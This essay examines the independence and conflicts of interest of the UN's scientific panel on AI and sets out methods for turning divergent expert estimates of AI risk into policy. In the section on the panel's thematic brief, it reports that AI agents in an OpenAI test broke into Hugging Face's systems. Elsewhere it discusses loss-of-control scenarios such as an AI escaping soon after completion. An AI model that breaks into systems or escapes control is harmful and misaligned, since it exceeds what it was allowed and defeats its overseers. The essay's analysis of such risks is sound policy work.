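The members also elected as co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner who is well known for his public warnings about catastrophic harm from AI. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety, and a finding that advanced AI is dangerous would strengthen the case for its work. LawZero started in 2025 with $30 million in funding, according to PYMNTS' *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI*. Its backers included the Future of Life Institute, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, the research organisation of Google's former chair Eric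 Schmidt. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page mentions Bengio's post at LawZero, so this stake is public.

A member's job doesn't always explain what the member says. In September 2026, a reporter asked Barral about a former Anthropic employee's claim that AI developers thought the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. She replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, made a similar complaint about talk of killer robots, and Bengio called for a rational discussion instead of shouting. Neither Ressa nor Bengio works for a large AI company, so their partial agreement makes it harder to dismiss Barral's remark as her employer's view.

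### Critics of the first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. The report's central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

A week later, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the panel had not yet demonstrated its independence. They wrote that they had no evidence that any interest had captured the panel and didn't doubt the integrity of its prominent members, but complained that readers had no way to check whether it was independent. The panel's report named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions and included no declarations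 of the members' interests.

Critics also objected to the panel's evidence. The panel had warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but its claims about what AI can do relied heavily on figures from developers and groups close to them. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, checked the three references for the panel's claims about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Two led to Anthropic's own pages and the third to a blog post by a participant in Glasswing, Anthropic's project involving the model.

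The blogger could do this because the panel had listed references that traced its claims to evidence. That evidence came from parties with a stake, which may be hard to avoid when few outsiders have used a model. But the panel could have marked such claims as the developer's own, as medical journals do when a drug company pays for a trial.

Disagreements among the members are harder to trace. The panel presented a broad consensus and added that "no member endorses every point". A minister can't tell from that whether 36 members thought a risk was serious and four disagreed, or whether the panel split evenly and settled on a vague sentence. Tucker and colleagues wanted the panel to set out competing views and the basis for each.

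They also thought the emphasis on catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) found that the report leaned in the companies' favor instead, because it promotes the rapid spread of AI to poorer countries, which would need private investment. Both could be right, since the report covers many subjects. But neither finding shows that a member's stake caused the lean, and the panel hasn't explained how it chose and ranked its topics.

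Even defining AI can involve a choice of this kind. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compared the panel's definition with earlier ones. In 2019, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives". The panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", and leaves out the people who design them. Salvaggio thinks this wording hides the developers' responsibility. That may be reading too much into a definition. But experts choose a definition before they weigh any evidence, just as they do when classifying Douglas's borderline tumours, and a reader can't see who argued for this one.

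The critics have ties too. Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the group's work depends on grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network, which shares its name with one of the panel's funders. Another of the five, Tatjana Titareva, later helped write *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which believes its own proposal for an international panel influenced the UN's plans. The July disclosure doesn't mention the Center, though Titareva may not have been working with it then.

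Most of these ties are listed beneath the July article, so readers can take them into account. They can also check the main criticism, that declarations are missing, by looking in the report themselves.

### What the critics proposed

Tucker and colleagues asked the panel to publish members' declarations and the size and conditions of each donation. They also wanted a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules for recusal. Donors would pay into a common pool so that no government's money was tied to a particular piece of work. The panel would publish summaries of its meetings and its method for reaching conclusions, including how it treats minority views.

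Publishing a record of the panel's deliberations might make members slower to change their minds, as with seismic evaluators. Members with jobs at AI companies might also speak less freely if their employers could read what they said. The panel could avoid most of these problems by publishing the competing arguments without names, as SHELF does, and the declarations with names.

The critics also wanted to separate the scientific work of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from its secretariat, which the UN's technology office coordinates and which provides administrative and other support. They said it was unclear whether governments could filter the panel's reports. The panel says in its FAQ that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work and that the panel's findings don't need UN review or approval. On members' interests, it only repeats there that members must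 disclose them.

### A report on one company

The missing recusal rules became more important when the panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, because the brief was about a single company's failure. During a test at OpenAI that summer, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system.

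Google DeepMind competes with OpenAI, and Microsoft is one of OpenAI's major investors. On an FDA committee, employees of Google DeepMind or Microsoft would probably have needed a waiver to judge the incident. The UN resolution has no such rule, and nobody has to tell readers whether these members took part. Oweke also notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released this one as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were meeting in New York. Guterres then encouraged outside experts, including some from leading AI companies, to engage with the brief, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

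Three of the July critics, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), objected to the result in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argued that the brief treated a company's careless security as a mystery about its model's behaviour. The panel had partly anticipated this objection, since its press release gives neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But the panel called the agents' apparent goals the more serious concern, and the critics think their written messages are poor evidence that the agents have goals at all.

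The critics also quote the brief on extinction, which says that some experts consider it plausible, others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and "no reliable estimate" of its likelihood is available. So the panel, like the RAND researchers who wrote the report for Congress, declined to give a number. This spares it from deciding whose estimate deserves more weight. The critics objected that this apparently neutral position still served to justify concern about a scenario that scientists dispute.

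Four days after the brief appeared, the British newspaper Byline Times published an investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). It reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. The headline quotes only the word "conflicts" from the UN. The UN may have accepted that particular members had a problem, or merely that members had declared interests, as the resolution requires. No other outlet appears to have confirmed the story, and neither the UN nor the panel seems to have published a reply.

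Even if the ties are as close as the newspaper claims, it isn't clear which way they would bias a member. A donor who owns part of an AI company may also give money to people who warn about AI, and could gain from either warnings or reassurance. The newspaper's report is a good reason to ask for the declarations, but weak evidence that anyone's judgement changed.

Published declarations would let outsiders test such claims. In October 2026, the advocacy group UN Watch (2026) compared the annual disclosures of the UN's human rights experts with donors' tax filings and grant records, and claimed to have found $11.8 million in support that the experts had not disclosed. UN Watch is a fierce critic of those experts, and some of its figures are estimates, but anyone who doubts them can repeat the comparison. Outsiders cannot check the AI panel this way without its members' declarations.

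As of mid-November 2026, the panel doesn't appear to have changed its conflict rules. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms of reference in 2027, when the next annual report is also due.

### Keeping companies outside the panel

The UN could have given companies a separate role. In May 2025, before the resolution passed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that companies advise the experts through an industry council, with a second council for civil society. Each working group could include up to three specialists with industry ties. This is close to consulting insiders without giving them a vote. The limit of three also covers the industry as a whole, while the UN's limit applies to each affiliation separately.

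Companies' interests are much more visible in another UN body, the AI for Good Global Commission. The UN convened it with its telecommunications agency, and its members include the heads of Amazon and Nvidia and a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission*. Its critics have reason to worry about its influence, but people are unlikely to mistake it for a neutral body.

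The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026, is closer to the Oxford proposal. A team of researchers writes it with advice from a panel of experts nominated by about thirty governments and several international organisations. Companies and civil-society groups can comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to change. The chair takes final responsibility for the content, so he is an integrator in the sense used for seismic studies.

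Bengio chairs both the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel, so if they reach the same conclusion, a government shouldn't count them as two independent opinions. Readers can trace the report's claims through its references and look up where its contributors work, but an affiliation doesn't reveal shares or grants. The writers describe experts as divided over how likely people are to lose control of AI, but they don't show which contributors hold which view.

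### The climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has had much longer to work on these problems. It adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after a crisis over its credibility. Authors declare their interests in confidence, and a committee can review difficult cases.

A 2026 Guardian investigation, summarised in National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests*, suggests that this doesn't work very well. The journalists examined the 223 lead authors in the working group that assesses ways to cut emissions, and identified 20 cases that raised strong concerns. Eleven had links to Saudi Arabia, including two authors employed by its state oil company, Saudi Aramco. Others involved environmental campaigning and sustainable finance, so the stakes weren't all on one side. Yet in March 2026 the committee had reported finding no conflicts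 among the authors.

The IPCC explained that nobody had referred an author to the committee because the working groups' vice-chairs had resolved every potential conflict. One of the seven vice-chairs in the group under investigation was a senior adviser to the Saudi energy ministry and had represented Saudi Arabia in climate negotiations that June. That doesn't show that she handled any declaration improperly. But appointing a committee to check the authors had only moved the problem to the vice-chairs, who decide which cases the committee sees.

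An IPCC spokesperson replied that no single author or country determines a report's conclusions, because large and varied teams write the reports, which then go through several rounds of review. That is a reasonable defence of the reports, and readers can check it more easily than they can check how the IPCC handles conflicts of interest. The chapters cite the research behind each finding, and the summary for policymakers refers back to the chapters. Governments approve that summary line by line, so their interests can affect the wording, but readers can compare it with the scientists' chapters.

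| Body | Who controls the wording | Tracing a conclusion to evidence | Tracing it to interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel on AI | Its 40 members | References, but no published method for choosing topics or settling disputes | Some employers are public; the July report has no declarations |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and writers | References | Names and affiliations |
| IPCC | Authors write the chapters; governments approve the summary | References in the chapters, which readers can compare with the summary | Affiliations are public; declarations are confidential |

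The IPCC said that data-protection law prevented it from giving details of its conflict reviews. Tucker and colleagues point out that the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the EU, nevertheless publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database. Such details matter because an affiliation can mislead. The IPCC listed one of the two Aramco employees under Imperial College London, where he holds an honorary post, and readers did not learn that Aramco paid his salary until a team of journalists found out.

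## How can policy be made without one agreed estimate?

The UN panel and the RAND researchers both declined to give a probability of catastrophe from AI, but governments still have to decide what to do about the risk. Analysts can give them each expert's estimate separately. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, generally prefers this to combining the estimates, because experts may be using very different models of the science, and the combined answer may then represent nobody's judgement. Keith, who had collected climate experts' judgements with Morgan, made a similar case about climate change in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996).

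Suppose one expert thinks a dangerous AI system would escape within a week of its completion, and another thinks people would lose control gradually over thirty years. The average is about fifteen years, which neither expert believes. A government that prepared for a loss of control in fifteen years would be far too late if the first expert is right, and might watch for the wrong signs if the second is right.

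Morgan is firmest about estimates that feed into a non-linear model, where a small change in the input can greatly change the output. Suppose a computer worm starts on one machine. One expert expects the number of infected machines to double 2 times in a day, and another expects it to double 10 times. If an analyst averages the two estimates first, the result is 6 doublings, or 64 machines. If the analyst instead calculates the number of machines from each estimate, the results are 4 and 1,024, which average 514.

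Keeping estimates separate also changes how an organiser should choose the experts. Morgan wants them to cover every major view in the field, but not in any particular proportion, so adding two more safety researchers who agree with the first four would achieve nothing. An organiser could still bias the results by leaving a view out.

Morgan brought a junior colleague to most of his own interviews. The colleague had recently reviewed the literature but did not yet have a reputation or professional stake in the field. When an expert gave an answer that contradicted published work, the colleague would point this out. Sometimes the expert had forgotten the work and changed the answer, but more often the expert explained why the work deserved little trust.

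### Does the disagreement change the decision?

Once the estimates are separate, an analyst can work out what each one implies for the policy. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, suggests doing this when experts' judgements differ.

Suppose a safety rule costs 1 unit and would halve the risk of a disaster that would cost 100 units. If the probability of the disaster is *p*, the rule prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 100 × *p*, or 50*p*. The rule is worth its cost when 50*p* is more than 1, or when *p* is above 2%.

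Two experts who put the risk at 5% and 50% disagree by a factor of ten, but both should support the rule, since they value it at 2.5 and 25 units, and both values exceed its cost. The minister doesn't need to know who is right. If the experts instead put the risk at 0.1% and 5%, the first values the rule at only 0.05 units, less than it costs, and should oppose it, so the minister has to decide between them.

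A panel can agree about one measure and disagree about another. The table compares each measure with doing nothing, using invented costs and the earlier panel's five risk estimates of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worth it above | Experts who should support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make companies register safety tests | 0.02 | 10% | 0.2% | 4 of 5 |
| The safety rule | 1 | 50% | 2% | 3 of 5 |
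| Halt development | 20 | 90% | 22% | 1 of 5 |

The choice of pooling formula matters only for the most expensive measure, a halt. The panel's arithmetic mean of 23% is just high enough to justify a halt, but its median of 5% is not. Either figure is high enough to justify the other two measures.

Experts may also disagree about how well a safety rule would work. Someone who puts the risk at 5% but thinks the rule would remove only a tenth of it should value the rule at 0.5 units and oppose it. The analyst therefore needs each expert's view of both the risk and the rule's effect.

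The test also rewards small lies near the threshold, as in Boutilier's example of the mayor and the banquet hall. Collecting the estimates before anyone works it out would make these lies harder, but an expert who follows the policy debate could probably guess roughly where the threshold will be.

### Weighing without a formula

Leaving estimates uncombined can be impractical. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, a paper on forecasting how long patients will live, accepts that separate estimates are sometimes reasonable. But it adds that analysts often need a single distribution to put into a larger model, because the model has other uncertain parts and the number of scenarios soon becomes unmanageable. If five experts each gave one estimate and the model had four other assumptions with three plausible values each, a minister would receive 405 sets of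 results.

A minister who refuses to combine the estimates still weighs them when she decides. If she hears 0.1% and 5% and adopts the safety rule because she thinks it is worth the money, she is acting as though the weighted average is above 2%, the risk at which the rule breaks even. That means giving the second expert at least 39% of the weight. If she rejects the rule, she is giving that expert less. Her decision implies a range for the weight even if she never thought of a number.

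The minister could avoid weighting the estimates by choosing the option she would regret less if it proved wrong. If she adopts the rule and the 0.1% expert is right, she has wasted 0.95 units. If she rejects it and the 5% expert is right, she has lost 1.5 units, so she should adopt it. But this method makes the decision depend on the most extreme estimates. Had the second expert said 3%, the loss from rejecting the rule would have been only 0.5 units, and she should have rejected it. An expert who believes the risk is 3% and wants the rule can therefore get it adopted by saying 5%.

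Even without one agreed estimate, someone has to weigh the experts' estimates, so the choice is whether an analyst or the minister does it. The minister is accountable to voters, and people can see which experts she sided with. However, she knows less about AI than the analyst and has political stakes of her own.

### Lohn's confidence triplets

A minister might find the weighing easier if she knew how much evidence was behind each estimate. An expert who has studied a great deal of evidence and one who has almost none can both say 20%. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a way to show the difference. He would describe an expert's view with a *confidence triplet*, three numbers that add up to one:

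- *C*, the expert's certainty that a catastrophe will happen
- *N*, the expert's certainty that it won't
- *I*, the expert's ignorance

In the theory Lohn uses, *Belief* in a catastrophe is *C*, the strength of the evidence for it. *Plausibility* is 1 − *N*, where *N* is the strength of the evidence against it. The ordinary probability is *C*/(*C* + *N*), which ignores *I*, the weight assigned to neither side.

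An analyst can ask experts for these numbers or build them from a probability. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 20%. If the analyst assumes she has no ignorance, her triplet is [0.2, 0.8, 0]. If he thinks she is only 30% reliable on this subject, he multiplies the first two numbers by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance, giving [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Belief is now 6% and Plausibility 76%. The probability is still 20%, but the minister can see that it is based on very little knowledge.

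Triplets could also reveal what a disagreement is about. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics put the risk at about 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same Belief, 0.05%, and differed only over how strong the evidence against a catastrophe was. He doesn't think this happened, given the reasons the groups gave, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

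The reliability figure brings back the problem of who weighs the experts. If the analyst rates the same expert as 90% reliable, Plausibility falls from 76% to 28%. Discounting experts for having a stake also raises Plausibility, whether their estimates are reassuring or alarming. A company researcher's estimate of 1% gives a Plausibility of 1% if the analyst trusts her completely and about 70% if he rates her as 30% reliable. A minister who looked only at Plausibility would therefore become more worried each time she learned that an expert had a conflict of interest.

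Combining triplets requires further choices. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, which is the chance that at least one of them has good evidence (1 − 0.85 × 0.8). If the experts instead assign the remainder to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives a Belief of 3% and another gives 4.2%.

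Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce strange results and that there have been too few AI catastrophes to test whether triplets are more accurate than probabilities. His simplest recommendation, which doesn't depend on the rules, is that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

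Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that policy should not use estimates of extinction risk from AI at all. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, two of which are unavailable for this risk. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. The other is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids by combining records of small impacts with physics, but there is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it.

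That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call probabilities based on it "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record can't show whose judgement to trust about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. Few ordinary questions involve probabilities that low, and overestimating them barely worsens his score. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two forecasters answered different questions, it would take around a hundred million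 questions to identify the better one with a logarithmic score.

A better-designed test would need far fewer questions. Under the same assumptions, it would take about 100,000 if both forecasters answered the same ones, and only about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Even 1,000 is far more than any forecasting tournament has asked about rare events, so the practical conclusion still holds.

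Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because of self-selection among AI researchers and partly because a high estimate can show loyalty to the safety community. They say there are also reasons the estimates might be too low, but leave those aside because they think anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom bears the burden of proof. They have their own public position to protect, since they had already argued against restrictions on open AI models.

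They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they think such restrictions would probably increase the risk.

The best answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, which a reader gave in a comment on the essay, is that if people can't justify saying the risk is 5%, they can't justify treating it as zero either. A government that accepts only policies that would be worthwhile at zero risk is in effect using an estimate of zero. It would reject the safety rule in the example, which is the right decision only if the risk is below 2%. The reader also asked why policies shouldn't have to be helpful if the risk is high, and how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions would increase a risk that nobody can estimate.

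Replacing numbers with words wouldn't help much. Morgan once asked members of a scientific committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency what probabilities they attached to words such as "likely". The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude. A minister who hears that catastrophe is "unlikely" may have no better idea of the risk than one who hears 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the burden of proof determines what to do when nobody knows the risk. This principle is reasonable for a very costly measure such as halting development, and they say that justification matters most when a policy is expensive and its costs fall unevenly. The principle is much less convincing for a rule that requires companies to register their tests.

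Their warning about very large losses is harder to answer. Some people count extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it would prevent all future lives. If the disaster in the example caused a loss of 100,000 units instead of 100, the safety rule would be worth its cost at any risk above 0.002%, and even the expert who says 0.1% should support it. The probabilities would then hardly matter, and the argument would be about how much future lives are worth, a question on which AI experts have no special authority.

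### What a panel of 272 experts can tell a minister

Policymakers will keep seeing pooled figures despite criticism. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest recent sets. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three.

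The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years, and each rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that nobody would add new safeguards, and once assuming that governments and organisations would make practical, cost-effective efforts. The table shows the average probability of a catastrophe for some of the highest-rated risks.

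| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI systems pursuing the wrong goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts estimated that, without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With them, five still did, and none fell below 5%. A minister can learn from this that a large group of specialists thinks ordinary safeguards could prevent many of the worst outcomes. But the experts may have imagined very different safeguards, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short.

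These figures are estimates of catastrophe, not extinction. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. A minister can't tell which of these an expert had in mind, and she can't add the figures together because one disaster could fall under several headings.

An average can also hide the disagreement that matters for a decision. Suppose everyone on one panel says the risk is about 21.5%, while on another a quarter say 80% and the rest say 2%. Both panels have the same average. But if a measure were worth taking only when the risk is above 10%, the first panel would support it unanimously and three-quarters of the second would oppose it. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. They say that all their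 data are public, so an analyst should be able to count how many experts fall on each side of a threshold.

They also warn that their experts specialise in AI risk and have no proven record as forecasters. People who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and they may worry most about their own specialities. The study's margins of error, such as the 95% interval of 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities, allow only for chance differences between experts, so a bias that most of the panel shared would not widen them.

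The declarations of interest do little to show whether there was such a bias. The five core researchers declare no competing interests. For the panel members who are also listed as authors, the only disclosure is that some "may hold positions in organizations with commercial or policy interests". Panel members needed either at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory or a safety organisation, or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. That work would have given most of them a stake.

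Saeri and colleagues argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting only totals limits the influence of individual interests. This probably reduces pressure from employers and famous colleagues, but it also prevents readers from checking whether people with shares or safety grants gave different answers.

At least one of the five core researchers, Peter Slattery, helped create the study's list of 24 risks, so he has a professional interest in the list's success that the declaration doesn't mention. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design, though Saeri and colleagues say it had no influence on the data or the conclusions. The experts gave most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to AI developers and governments, a conclusion that could benefit a bank that uses AI. None of this shows that the bank or the researchers biased the results.

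A future study could ask experts about their stakes and publish the range of estimates for each group without naming anyone. If shareholders and grant-holders both put a risk above the threshold for a measure, a minister could approve the measure without deciding which group was biased.
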